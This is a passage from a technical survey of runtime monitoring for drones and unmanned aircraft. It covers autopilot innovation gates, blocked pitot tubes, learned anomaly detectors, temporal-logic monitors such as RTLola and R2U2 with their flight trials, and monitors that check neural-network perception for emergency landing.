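The model can be simple, as in an older rule from ArduPilot's *GPS Failsafe and Glitch Protection*. The autopilot projects the last GPS position forward at the last known velocity. It accepts the new position if it lies within 5 metres of the projection, or within 10 m/s² multiplied by the square of the time since the last position. After two seconds, the time-based limit is 40 metres. The rule needs no uncertainty estimate, but it cannot tighten the limit when the sensors are working well.

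### What the autopilots do after a rejection

PX4, the other widely used open-source autopilot, has a separate gate for each type of measurement, set in standard deviations. It records a test ratio, which is the innovation divided by its limit. In both PX4 and ArduPilot, the filter rejects a measurement when this ratio is above 1. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* gives values below 0.3 as typical of good sensors in flight.

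Continued rejections are harder to handle because the test, like a two-channel comparator, does not show whether the prediction or the measurement is wrong. The prediction also deteriorates, since inertial sensors of this kind can keep it accurate on their own for only a few seconds. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the filter at first ignores GPS readings outside the gate, but usually resets its position and velocity to the GPS values after about 7 seconds. The reset corrects the estimate if the inertial sensors have drifted, but corrupts it if the GPS is still wrong.

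PX4 lets the user choose between two GPS modes. The default mode assumes that GPS is generally reliable and resets to it when no other source of horizontal position is in use. The "dead-reckoning" mode avoids resetting while another source of position or velocity, such as airspeed or optical flow, is available. If someone switches on a faulty GPS receiver in mid-flight, the default mode moves the estimate to the false position, whereas dead-reckoning mode rejects the data. Neither mode can detect faulty GPS data at start-up, because there is no earlier estimate to compare it with.

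Both autopilots can run several filters at once on different sensors. With two inertial units and two magnetometers, PX4 can run four filters, one for each combination, and select the one with the most consistent data. With three or more inertial units, it can also use the median to isolate a faulty gyroscope faster. By default it runs only one filter, which protects against a sensor that stops sending data but not against one whose errors are too large for the filter and controls to handle.

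ArduPilot's *EKF3 Affinity and Lane Switching* describes a similar arrangement with one filter, or "lane", per inertial unit. The autopilot accumulates an error score for each lane relative to the one in use, and switches when another is better by a set margin. By default, all lanes use the same GPS receiver, barometer, magnetometer and airspeed sensor, so a fault in one of these can affect every lane. Users can assign different sensors to different lanes. In a simulated test with two airspeed sensors, one froze, and the autopilot changed lanes after the aircraft sped up. At constant speed, a frozen sensor's reading can match the filter's prediction indefinitely.

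ArduPilot also has a failsafe for when the position estimate itself becomes unreliable. It triggers when two of the three scores for compass, position and velocity exceed a threshold for one second. In autonomous modes, the aircraft then lands by default. ArduPilot suggests a threshold of 0.8 to 1.0 to make the failsafe trigger less often, but the aircraft may then fly further off course before it lands. With a threshold of 0.6, the failsafe reacts faster but can trigger a landing during an aggressive manoeuvre.

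### Two blocked pitot tubes

Two real flights in PX4's *Airspeed Validation* show how much the choice of check matters. In the first, rain blocked the pitot tube and the airspeed reading suddenly dropped. PX4 compared the reading with ground speed minus wind and added up the amount by which the difference exceeded a threshold, so that a larger error would trigger the check sooner. The total took two seconds to reach its limit, and PX4 waited another two seconds before declaring the sensor invalid.

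The load-factor check would have triggered immediately. The lowest speed at which a wing can support the aircraft is

V = Vₛ√n

where Vₛ is the stall speed in level flight and n is the load factor, or lift divided by weight. This aircraft had a stall speed setting of 12 metres per second and was flying roughly level, so n was about 1 and any reading well below 12 was implausible. PX4 leaves this check off by default because it often gives false alarms during manual landings, when the aircraft really does slow to near its stall speed.

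In the second flight, ice formed in the tube. The check against throttle and pitch caught the fault after four seconds of inconsistent readings. The check against ground speed would have taken over a minute longer, because PX4 also estimates a scale factor that corrects the airspeed sensor for calibration and installation errors. That factor rose to compensate for the ice and kept the innovation within its limits until the airspeed reading began to fall very quickly.

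On the ScanEagle in Queensland, by contrast, the airspeed reading was too high and the nose was up. The load-factor check catches only low readings, and the throttle-and-pitch check works only when the nose is down. Of the three checks, only the comparison with ground speed could have helped.

ArduPilot's *Using an Airspeed Sensor* describes a cruder version of that comparison, which is off by default. The user sets the highest wind speed the aircraft should meet, and the autopilot can disable the sensor if airspeed and ground speed differ by more than that. A post in the forum thread *AHRS_WIND_MAX and ARSPD_WIND_MAX* gives the example of a 20 m/s limit on an aircraft that cruises at 40 m/s. That limit would detect a blocked tube that reads near zero. But the ScanEagle's 70-knot reading would have passed even if the aircraft had actually been flying at 40 knots in still air, because the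 difference is only 15 m/s.

### Detectors learned from flight data

An engineer must write each of these relations in advance. A learned detector instead derives normal behaviour from recorded flights, which is useful when nobody has an accurate model of the aircraft. Researchers usually report its performance as precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of anomalies that raise an alarm.

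In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues built a detector called Superialist for a simulated drone running PX4's obstacle-avoidance software. It uses only the heading commands, split into five-second windows. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, was trained on 17,191 windows recorded well away from obstacles. It reconstructs unfamiliar patterns less accurately than familiar ones, so the reconstruction error serves as a residual. The error was below 0.05 for most normal windows, and Superialist raises an alarm when the average over four overlapping windows exceeds 0.3.

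Three of the researchers labelled the test flights by hand. A flight was "uncertain" if the drone moved erratically or indecisively, and "unsafe" if it came within a metre of an obstacle or took an obviously risky path.

| What the alarm should indicate | Precision and recall, 189 varied flights | Precision and recall, 542 flights from an earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain behaviour | 90% and 84% | 96% and 93% |
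| An unsafe flight | 43% and 52% | 74% and 87% |

The detector recognises uncertain flights well, but uncertainty is an imperfect sign of danger. Only 50% of the uncertain flights in the first set and 74% in the second were unsafe, while 36% and 11% of the unsafe flights, respectively, showed no significant uncertainty. A better autoencoder would only recognise uncertainty more accurately, so it could not fix this problem.

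The first alarm came on average 50 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle in one set, and 42 seconds before in the other. The drone was only about 3.5 metres from the obstacle at the first alarm. The warning could still be this long because a multirotor can hover while it searches for a path. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so it would not get as much warning at that distance.

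The precision figures also depend on the share of flights that are unsafe. In the more varied set, 25 of the 189 flights were unsafe, and the detector raised an alarm on 17 of the 164 safe ones. If only one flight in 100 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 20 would be correct. The true figure might be higher, because a search algorithm had placed the obstacles to cause trouble even in the flights that turned out safe.

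Recordings of real flights are a harder test. ALFA is a public set of 47 fixed-wing flights, most of them with engine or control-surface faults. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TGTV*, combined several neural networks to analyse four-second windows of its telemetry, using 48 inputs that include seven physical residuals. On flights held out from training, the detector had a recall of 90% and an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines precision and recall, so these values imply a precision of about 94%. The best of 11 alternatives reached an F1 of 0.90. Wang and colleagues intend the system for reviewing flights afterwards and give no warning times.

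Kabaoglu and Sariel's UAV-SEAD dataset has 1,396 real PX4 flights, totalling more than 52 hours, with no injected faults. In *AeroTSBoost*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one method on both datasets. They reduced each 9.6-second window to 18 simple statistics per channel, such as the mean, the range and the change from start to finish, and trained a set of decision trees on labelled examples.

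Wei and colleagues' detector achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.93 on unseen ALFA flights and 0.64 on unseen UAV-SEAD flights. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of windows that are abnormal. When they counted whole events instead of separate windows, F1 was 0.77 on ALFA and 0.41 on UAV-SEAD. They chose the alarm threshold using the test labels, so a deployed monitor would probably do worse.

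The averages combine very different scores for different faults. The area under the curve on unseen UAV-SEAD flights was 0.66 for errors in externally supplied position, 0.41 for mechanical and electrical faults, 0.26 for errors in global position and 0.10 for altitude errors. Four neural methods trained without fault labels, including an autoencoder, scored about 0.2 overall. High scores on ALFA are therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch the faults that occur in ordinary flying.

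AeroTSBoost would also need changes before it could run in flight, because it fills gaps in the data using later measurements. Its labels extend only 1.2 seconds beyond each window, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it can give early warning.

### Faults that leave a small residual

A slow drift can stay inside the gate indefinitely. For example, a simplified filter for a hovering drone might receive five GPS positions a second and correct its estimate by a tenth of each innovation. If the GPS position drifts by 5 centimetres per reading, the innovation settles at 50 centimetres, where each correction matches the drift. With a gate of 3 metres, the filter never rejects a reading, and after a minute the GPS position is 15 metres wrong. The drift can be even harder to detect if the filter also estimates velocity. A steady drift looks like motion at constant velocity, which involves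 no acceleration, so the accelerometer readings are consistent with it and the innovation shrinks towards zero. An attacker who transmits false GPS signals can exploit this by shifting the position gradually.

The opposite problem occurs when the aircraft does something the model does not cover. In PX4's example, a drone climbs a slope at a constant height above the ground. Its range finder correctly shows no change while the accelerometers show a climb, so the filter may reject a working sensor. In ArduPilot's example, a high-altitude balloon releases an aircraft. In the thin air, the airspeed sensor reads almost nothing while the GPS shows the aircraft moving fast, and the filter marks the airspeed sensor as faulty. ArduPilot has a setting to prevent this.

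Residuals are also little help in detecting a bad command that the aircraft carries out correctly. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) note in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* that physics-based detectors struggle with harmful commands that are valid under the communication protocol, such as an order to open the parachute during a climb. Blocking that order requires an explicit rule about when the parachute may open.

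## Writing plausibility checks as timed rules

In one of Schirmer's examples, a parachute may open only if the aircraft is more than 100 metres above the ground. A monitor can test this rule from a single reading, but most plausibility checks also involve time. For example, a climb command should produce a climb within a few seconds, and two speed sensors may disagree for a moment without either being faulty.

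Engineers can write such checks in ordinary code, but it is easy to make mistakes with timers and stored values. Schirmer wrote a rule about climbing after a command both in a specification language and by hand. The specification took three lines, which a compiler can turn into a working monitor. The handwritten version took 42 lines, including a separate thread for the timer.

### From a sentence to a rule

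"The two speed sources must agree" is too vague for a computer to test. Like a comparator, the rule needs a threshold and a persistence time. Suppose airspeed and ground speed arrive once a second and the aircraft never flies in more than 15 knots of wind. The rule could then be that the two speeds must not differ by more than 15 knots for three readings in a row.

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how conditions change over time. Two of its operators do most of the work here:

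- "Always within" a time interval, written □[a,b], means that a condition holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now.
- "Eventually within" a time interval, written ◇[a,b], means that it holds at one or more of those moments.

Without an interval, the operators cover the rest of the flight. If a is the airspeed and g the ground speed, the rule becomes

□ ◇[0,2] (|a − g| ≤ 15)

In words, at every moment of the flight, the speeds agree at the current reading or at one of the next two, which rules out three disagreements in a row.

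The interval also makes a rule testable. A monitor cannot show during a flight that "the aircraft eventually lands" is false, because the aircraft could still land later. It can determine whether "the aircraft lands within 40 seconds of the command" is true or false at most 40 seconds after the command.

The same rule can be a set of equations between streams, which are sequences of values that grow as the flight goes on. An input stream carries readings, an output stream calculates something from other streams, and a trigger raises an alarm when its condition is true:

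```
input airspeed: Float64
input ground_speed: Float64
output apart := abs(airspeed - ground_speed) > 15.0
output run := if apart then run.offset(by: -1, or: 0) + 1 else 0
trigger run >= 3 "Speed sources disagree"
```

The fourth line counts consecutive disagreements by adding one to its previous value, or starting from zero if there is none. The table applies the rule to seven invented readings.

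| Second | Airspeed | Ground speed | Difference | Run | Verdicts on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 51 | 4 | 0 | Second 0 passes |
| 1 | 70 | 52 | 18 | 1 | Second 1 is open |
| 2 | 57 | 51 | 6 | 0 | Seconds 1 and 2 pass |
| 3 | 68 | 50 | 18 | 1 | Second 3 is open |
| 4 | 71 | 50 | 21 | 2 | Seconds 3 and 4 are open |
| 5 | 73 | 49 | 24 | 3 (alarm) | Second 3 fails; 4 and 5 are open |
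| 6 | 58 | 49 | 9 | 0 | Seconds 4, 5 and 6 pass |

The single jump at second 1 causes no alarm, but the longer one causes an alarm at second 5. The trigger and the formula can differ at the end of a recording. If this recording had stopped at second 4, the run would have reached only 2 and the trigger would not have fired. The formula would still have failed, because Schirmer's definition requires an "eventually" to come true before the recording ends.

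A formula can also give a margin, called its robustness. The margin for one reading is 15 minus the difference. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in its interval, and "always" takes the smallest. The margins at seconds 3 to 5 are −3, −6 and −9, so "eventually" gives −3 for that interval. No other interval in the table has a lower value, so the rule failed by 3 knots, and a limit of 18 knots would have prevented the alarm. Engineers can use this margin to choose limits from recorded flights.

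### Streams with a known memory

The equations above are in RTLola, a language that computer scientists at Saarland University developed from an earlier one called Lola. Lola assumes that all readings arrive together, while RTLola also handles sensors that run at different rates. If an engineer adds two streams that may not have new values at the same moment, the compiler rejects the equation until the engineer specifies what to use when one stream has no new value, such as its last known value.

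An aircraft's monitor must not run out of memory in flight, so the compiler calculates beforehand how much memory it needs. It builds a graph of which streams use which others and how far back in time each reference goes. The run counter needs one stored value, however long the flight lasts. The compiler also uses the graph to find circular definitions that have no solution or more than one.

A ten-second average of an accelerometer that reports 100 times a second covers 1,000 readings. If the monitor updates the average only once a second, it can store a sum and a count for each of the ten seconds and combine them, instead of storing every reading. A median can't be calculated this way and may require every reading, so Schirmer advises against using medians in flight. Rules that create a new timer for each waypoint or nearby aircraft need a limit on how many timers can exist at once.

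*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) uses the language to cross-check GPS against an accelerometer. Its introductory example integrates acceleration twice to get a position, and raises an alarm if this differs from the GPS position by more than half a metre. This rule would be fragile in practice. A constant acceleration error of only 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of half a metre after ten seconds, so the alarm would soon go off even with a healthy GPS receiver. The paper's experiments use a different rule, based on changes in speed over ten seconds.

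### Early verdicts and "maybe"

A rule about the future sometimes can't be judged until later readings arrive, as the last column of the table shows. *R2U2* (Rozier and Schumann, 2017) describes a monitoring system that began at NASA's Ames Research Center and has two observers for each such rule. The first reports a pass or a fail as soon as the readings determine the result, along with the time the result applies to. At second 5 in the table, it would report that the rule had failed for second 3.

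At every time step, the second observer outputs true, false or maybe for the current moment. At second 3 it would output "maybe". This regular output shows that the monitor is still running, whereas silence from the first observer could mean either that the verdict is still open or that the monitor has crashed. It also suits flight software that expects an input on every cycle.

One of R2U2's example rules requires the aircraft to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command. If the aircraft reaches that height in 25 seconds, the rule passes immediately. If the engine fails after five seconds, the verdict stays at "maybe" until the 40 seconds are up. A separate rule about climb rate would catch the problem sooner.

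R2U2 can run as software or on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure. The FPGA version evaluates rules in parallel with the flight computer, without using its processor time. Engineers can load new rules without rebuilding the circuit. NASA's Swift, an electric unmanned aircraft with a 13-foot wingspan, already had flight certification, so R2U2 could only read from its data bus. This prevented a faulty monitor from sending false data to the flight software, but also meant the monitor could not correct anything.

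The R2U2 team also tested the system on a real fault from the Swift. A configuration mismatch had overflowed the buffers between the aircraft's magnetometer and another computer, corrupting more and more data packets, and the Swift stayed on the ground for 48 hours while engineers looked for the cause. The team wrote rules about the packet rate, the number of bad packets and whether the magnetometer reading changed when the aircraft turned. On the recorded data, R2U2 diagnosed the problem in real time, using a Bayesian network to distinguish faults that break the same rules. This was easier than diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, because the team had built the case study around this one.

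### Trials on ARTIS

ARTIS is the German Aerospace Center's family of unmanned research helicopters and fixed-wing aircraft. Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues spent about a year adding Lola monitors to it (*Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, 2017). They interviewed the engineers responsible for each component, wrote rules with them, and tried the rules on logs of known test runs.

One rule reports a jump in GPS position if the distance between two successive positions exceeds the distance the aircraft could have covered at its measured speed by more than a metre. Other rules check how often data arrives, detect periods of nearly constant speed, and track the mission software from one state to the next.

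On a laptop, the monitors processed logs of simulated flights of up to 15 minutes within seconds and used less than 1.5 MB of memory. In a trial that did not include a flight, Adolf and colleagues then ran them on a flight computer with a 1.8 GHz processor, connected to a simulated world. With three monitors running, the navigation, control and mission software still averaged 50 cycles a second. When the monitors processed readings in bursts of 100, the averages shifted to between 50.1 and 50.3. However, averages can hide single late cycles, which could disturb the controls.

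Three years later, Baumeister and colleagues moved the monitor to an FPGA on superARTIS, a large helicopter in the same family. The monitor received its data from the aircraft's logger, which already collected the position readings, so monitoring added no traffic to the data bus. The three sets of rules were a 12-sided geofence, checks on the GPS receiver alone, and the cross-check against the accelerometer.

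Each set needed less than 600 bytes of memory and drew at most 2.1 watts. But each used between 46% and 71% of the chip's logic, so all three would probably not have fitted on one chip without sharing circuits.

The team replayed old logs through the real flight software. The monitor, which could not influence the aircraft, detected all 12 geofence crossings. A second log came from an aircraft that people pushed by hand around an enclosed yard, where reflected signals caused GPS speed errors of up to 1.5 metres per second. The GPS checks reported 113 violations, many with the same cause, and the cross-check reported another 36.

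Those 36 alarms are weaker evidence for cross-checking than they seem. The published rule multiplies the average acceleration by 0.01 and allows the result to differ from the average change in GPS speed between updates by up to 0.5 metres per second. Even an acceleration equal to gravity would contribute only about 0.1 metres per second, so the alarms must have come almost entirely from jumps in the GPS speed, which a check on GPS alone could also have caught.

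The 2020 paper describes the flight test as scheduled. Schirmer's thesis treats it as completed and describes the geofence rules as running on an FPGA aboard superARTIS.

### From test rig to cargo drone

In the next RTLola project, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues worked for three years with Volocopter, a German company that designs electric multirotor aircraft (*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, 2024). The test flights used Volocopter's VoloDrone, a cargo aircraft that can carry up to 200 kg.

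The rules covered much more than sensor readings:

- The monitor should always be able to recognise a phase of flight, such as take-off or landing.
- If a remote-control computer from an outside supplier loses its main controller, it must switch to the secondary one within 200 milliseconds.
- The aircraft must stay inside its geofence, and the monitor estimates the time until a possible breach.
- Position broadcasts from nearby aircraft must match a second sensor, because an attacker can fake them.

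Another set covered the battery, the acceleration limits and disagreements between sensors before flight, but Volocopter kept its details confidential.

The engineers tested rules first on log files, then with simulated systems, then on the aircraft's own hardware and finally in flight. The rules stayed much the same, but the data arrived differently at each stage, for instance as a text file at first and over a network later. The team therefore put a translation layer around the monitor, so that the part that evaluates the rules did not have to change between stages and earlier test results still applied to it.

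Only some of the monitors were tested in flight. They ran in the ground station and reported to the remote pilot, but did not control the aircraft or start any emergency procedure. The trial therefore tested whether the monitors could follow a real flight, but not whether their alarms could safely trigger a response.

### Rules about a whole mission

The rules so far concern a sensor, a command or a boundary. A landing on a moving ship is harder to describe because it has stages. The aircraft flies to a point behind the ship, holds position there, moves above the deck and descends. A single formula covering every stage would be long and difficult to read.

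Schirmer proposes the temporal behaviour tree, which builds on the behaviour trees that robot programmers use to arrange tasks in sequence, in parallel or as fallbacks. It keeps that structure but replaces each task with a timed rule. For holding position, the rule could be that the aircraft eventually stays within 2 metres of a point 20 metres behind the ship for a set time.

After the flight, an algorithm looks for the division of the log into stages that gives the highest robustness. An engineer can then see, for example, that the approach was good but the hold was too short, not just that the landing broke the rules. A second algorithm looks for a small change to the recorded flight that would have made it satisfy the rules. It can process logs with more than 25,000 entries in under ten minutes, which is fast enough to be useful in development but too slow for a warning in flight.

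Other rules test a mission plan's assumptions during flight. A plan assumes that the aircraft will reach each waypoint in order and in reasonable time. Schirmer's monitor starts a timer at each waypoint and resets it when the aircraft comes within 5 metres of the next. In a flight test with ten waypoints and a 30-second limit, it reported that the aircraft took too long to reach one waypoint and never came close enough to the last. But the aircraft stayed within 10 metres of its planned path until the mission ended, so a check on its distance from the path alone would have found nothing wrong.

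Some rules are guaranteed to hold as long as a simpler assumption does. For example, a monitor should never command a parachute and a renewed climb at the same time. Schirmer's simplified specification can guarantee this if landings take place only inside the geofence. The monitor can check that assumption in flight and needs to evaluate the more complicated rule only if the assumption fails.

In *Predictive Varanus*, Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) try to get verdicts earlier by giving the monitor a model of what the system may do next. After each event, the monitor examines every continuation the model allows. If all of them satisfy a rule, it reports the rule as true, and if all of them break the rule, it reports it as false. Otherwise the verdict stays open. If an event does not fit the model, the monitor rejects it, because predictions from that model would no longer be meaningful.

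They tested it on a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear waste store, not on an aircraft. The model requires the rover to abort its mission after a high radiation reading. After such a reading, and two events before the abort, the monitor reported that the rover could not complete its mission. On a normal run, the monitor confirmed eight events before the mission ended that the rover would visit every waypoint. It could confirm completion only at the completion event, because an abort remained possible until then.

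The method gets slower as the model grows. Each rover event took about 1.8 milliseconds to process, but a densely connected artificial model with 200 states took about 700 milliseconds per event and more than six minutes to prepare. That delay might be acceptable for mission decisions, but not for control loops that run 50 times a second. The method can also predict only outcomes that the model contains. It cannot predict a broken wheel from a model of waypoints and radiation levels, or a blocked pitot tube from a model of a drone's mission unless that model includes the fault.

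### Where the rules come from

Even a monitor that evaluates its rules perfectly can be useless if the rules are wrong, so engineers try to start from documents that already state what safe operation requires. In Europe, operators planning riskier drone flights can use a standard method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. It defines the volume in which the aircraft will fly, a contingency volume around that, and a ground buffer in case of a crash.

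Schirmer's tool FencyCreator reads the map file from such an assessment and generates the geofence rules in RTLola. It also warns if the chosen buffers would split the flying area into separate pieces. Generating the rules avoids copying errors, but the distances can still be wrong. In simulations of a gyrocopter that cuts its engine and descends on a freely turning rotor, a 1,200-metre buffer was too small in a strong breeze. The rule triggered the descent at the intended line, but the wind carried some of the simulated aircraft past the buffer.

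Other rules come from the engineers' knowledge of the aircraft, and often need correcting. One R2U2 rule requires the aircraft to climb within two seconds after its nose has been up for 20 seconds. Without enough power the aircraft may be unable to climb, and the rule would have treated this normal behaviour as a fault. A refined version therefore applies only when the motor draws more than 30 amperes.

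Running the rules on old logs can find such mistakes with little effort. Adolf and colleagues used an extra tool to run rules over many logs and find suitable limits. Logs from healthy flights show how often a rule gives false alarms, but not whether it would detect a fault. The Volocopter team therefore also tested its monitors on recordings that broke the rules.

Published rules can contain errors, as two printed in the 2017 ARTIS paper do. One calculates the share of fuel used since the start but treats it as the share remaining, so it would signal that refuelling was urgent at the first reading. Any log would reveal this mistake. Another rule should report a landing that takes longer than 20 seconds, but it holds its timer at zero while the aircraft is in the landing state, so it can never raise an alarm. Only a recording of a slow landing would expose this error, because on normal flights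 the rule is right to raise no alarm.

The language itself can contain a mistake. Under the first definition of a time limit in temporal behaviour trees, a recording could pass a rule it should have failed. For example, if a rule required one event within ten steps and a second within the next ten, a recording with the events at steps 9 and 25 would pass, because the definition ignored the extra time between the stages. Schirmer has since corrected the definition.

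Schirmer also built a tool that tries to prove properties of the rules themselves, such as that two emergency responses can never start together. It found critical, previously unnoticed errors in existing aviation specifications. But such a proof covers only the properties an engineer thinks to state, and it cannot supply a rule for a danger nobody foresaw.

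## Checking learned perception and planning

Timed rules work well for quantities such as airspeed, height and battery charge. The output of a neural network that interprets camera images is harder to check this way, because no engineer can list every pattern of pixels that counts as grass. Its monitor has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how similar the image is to the training images or whether the output agrees with a map. When a language model plans a drone's next move, the plan is similarly hard to check, because nobody can write a complete rule for what makes a plan good.

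### Three questions about one output

Suppose a drone is about to land on ground that its network has labelled as grass. A monitor can check three different things about that label, and each check leaves something different unchecked.

| Question | Example of a warning sign | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input unlike the training data? | The image is foggy, and the training images were all clear | A familiar-looking road that the network labels as grass |
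| Is this output wrong? | A sharper image of the same patch shows a road | An object that the network mislabels in both images |
| Is this output possible here? | The map shows a lake at that position | A car parked on real grass, which the network overlooks |

Researchers call the first task out-of-distribution detection, and many monitors do only that. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue for judging a monitor instead by how well it discards the network's wrong outputs, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images may be poor at detecting errors, because a network can be right about those images and wrong about familiar ones.

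Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images can miss most of a network's errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and that the network is wrong about 30 of these and 45 of the 900 familiar ones. Rejecting all the unfamiliar images would remove only 30 of the 75 errors and discard 70 correct outputs.

Guérin and colleagues found in experiments on standard image datasets that very good scores for spotting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety. Ranking monitors by those scores also failed to identify the best one for catching errors. Part of the problem is that a network often misclassifies some of the images it was trained on, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out. A monitor that learns what is normal from all of those images will accept the misclassified ones as normal. Guérin and colleagues got better monitors by removing the misclassified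 images first.

Looking for unfamiliar inputs has the practical advantage of needing no examples of errors. A monitor that learns to recognise errors can learn only from those engineers have collected, and a new kind of error may not resemble them.

Other monitors check the network's internal activity. Dario and colleagues cite one called Dissector, which checks the neurons' activation patterns for signs of likely errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding an estimate if the network's internal representation lacks the features that its final calculation relies on, which for a runway might include its edges. This is meant to catch images that look normal and produce a confident estimate even though the network has not picked up the relevant features. The paper also calls this out-of-model-scope detection, but the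 two definitions differ, since an estimate can be wrong even when all the features are present.

### Operating limits in flight

A simple safeguard is to ignore a network's output outside the conditions its developers designed it for. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls these conditions the operational design domain. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested such limits at the German Aerospace Center. They used a network for detecting people on a landing pad, as an air taxi might need to do before landing, with mannequins in place of people.

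The limits were a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, a camera tilt of up to 10° and a geofence. The team flew a hexacopter 12 times in October 2022 and deliberately broke at least one limit on six of the flights. They then labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand.

| Images | Share of detections that were correct | Share of mannequins detected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 51% |
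| Only those within the limits | 96% | 87% |

The limits removed many images that the network handled badly. How much the results improved depends partly on how many such images the team chose to collect, so an operator who rarely leaves the limits would gain less. Within the limits, the network still missed about one mannequin in eight, and a monitor that checks only height, speed, tilt and position cannot detect those misses.

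For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The aircraft flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, so the height, speed and tilt checks had nothing to detect. A second monitor measured the images. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) were about the same as on other flights, but the share of pixels on an edge never exceeded 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the normal images. A threshold between those values would have caught this blur easily, but milder blur would be harder to separate from normal images. Both monitors reported to an operator on the ground and were not connected to the autopilot.

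### Choosing where to land in an emergency

An emergency landing is a harder test, because rejecting an output has a cost of its own. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, designed a system for a drone that has to come down over a city. It works in four steps:

1. From about 50 metres up, the camera takes an image, and a network labels every pixel as building, road, tree, low vegetation, person, moving car, parked car or background.
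2. The system excludes any spot with a road, building or car within 2 metres. It enlarges this radius by 70% to allow for errors in height and camera angle.
3. It groups the remaining pixels into a small number of sites and ranks them by hazard.
4. A monitor examines the best site. If it rejects that site, it moves on to the next.

The drone flies to the first site the monitor accepts and opens a parachute there. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and opens the parachute where it is, which is also what it would do without the system.

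The ranking gives equal weight to the surface and to the distance from danger:

H = 0.5 S + 0.5 D

S is 0 for low vegetation and 1 for trees, which may hide something. It is only 0.33 for people, on the assumption that the parachute makes the impact survivable. D is 1 when the nearest forbidden pixel is 2 metres from the centre of the site, and falls to 0 at 6 metres. A site that is all grass but 4 metres from a road scores 0.25. A site that is one-fifth trees and 6 metres from a road scores 0.1, so it ranks above the grass site.

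When the team ran steps 2 and 3 on hand-labelled training images, they found no errors, so the weak point was the network's labelling. They tried three ways of monitoring it:

- **High resolution:** the network normally works on a shrunken image, because a full-size one takes about a minute. This monitor runs the same network at full resolution on the small area around the proposed site.
- **Risk hierarchy:** if the network gives more than one category a score above 0.25, the monitor considers what they have in common. Uncertainty between tree and person is acceptable, because both count as safe. If the uncertainty is between tree and road, the monitor rejects the site.
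- **Repeated runs:** the monitor runs the network ten times with random parts switched off, and uses the variation between the results as a measure of uncertainty.

The team added the second and third monitors to the first. They tested the system on 70 images from flights not used to train the network, and again after altering the images to imitate faults and bad weather. They used hand-made labels to assign each site a true hazard of 1 if it contained any road, car or building, and between 0 and 0.5 otherwise. The safety gain is the reduction in this hazard. The printed formulas subtract in the opposite order, but positive values in the results mean greater safety. The table shows the averages for the high-resolution monitor.

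| Images | Gain over parachute, without monitor | Extra gain from monitor | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.50 | 0.14 | 82% | 11% |
| Altered brightness | 0.40 | 0.14 | 86% | 17% |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.10 | 66% | 20% |
| Motion blur | 0.32 | 0.03 | 94% | 51% |

Choosing a landing site was much safer than opening the parachute on the spot, and most of the benefit came from the landing system rather than the monitor. On unaltered images, the monitor provided a little over a fifth of the total gain. It caught more unsafe sites on images with motion blur than in any other condition, but it helped least there because it also rejected half of the safe sites. When the monitor rejects a safe site, the drone must use a lower-ranked site or open the parachute.

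The more cautious monitors had the same problem. Adding the risk hierarchy raised the share of unsafe sites rejected on unaltered images from 82% to 90%, but the total gain fell from 0.65 to 0.63. Repeated runs made almost no difference to safety and took about 35 seconds per image instead of 2, which is a long time for a drone in an emergency. Guerin and colleagues suggest that their network had too few of the layers this method depends on.

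The high-resolution monitor worked best because it received more detailed images. But it was the same network with the same training, so it would probably repeat any mistake caused by the training rather than by a lack of detail. Even on unaltered images, it accepted 18% of the unsafe sites, and Guerin and colleagues concluded that such monitors were not yet robust enough to ensure safety. The study also used still photographs that did not show the spot directly below the drone, so the team used the bottom centre of each image to represent it.

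### Newer results

Later work has found the same conflict between catching errors and keeping the system usable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* compared monitors for a network that detects cars in road images. It measured safety gain (here, the share of images in which the monitor caught an error) and availability cost (the share in which it rejected a correct output). When every missed object counted as an error, a monitor that decided at random had a higher safety gain (0.20) than any of the four trained monitors.

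The comparison changed when the study counted only misses that could cause a collision. A neural network caught about 85% of them but wrongly rejected 77% of all images, so a car that acted on its rejections would rarely drive itself. The study's own monitor, which uses readable rules learned from data, wrongly rejected only 3% but caught none of the dangerous misses. The test set contained only about a dozen such misses, so the exact percentages mean little, but neither monitor would be much use in practice.

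*NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to decide where an aircraft can land safely. A small network labels the image, and ordinary code turns the labels into a graph of regions, with facts such as "flat" or "near a person". The rules then pick out the safe regions from this graph. A region must also stay safe and keep roughly the same shape over several frames. OpenAI's language model o3 helped draft the rules, but experts checked them beforehand and no language model runs in flight.

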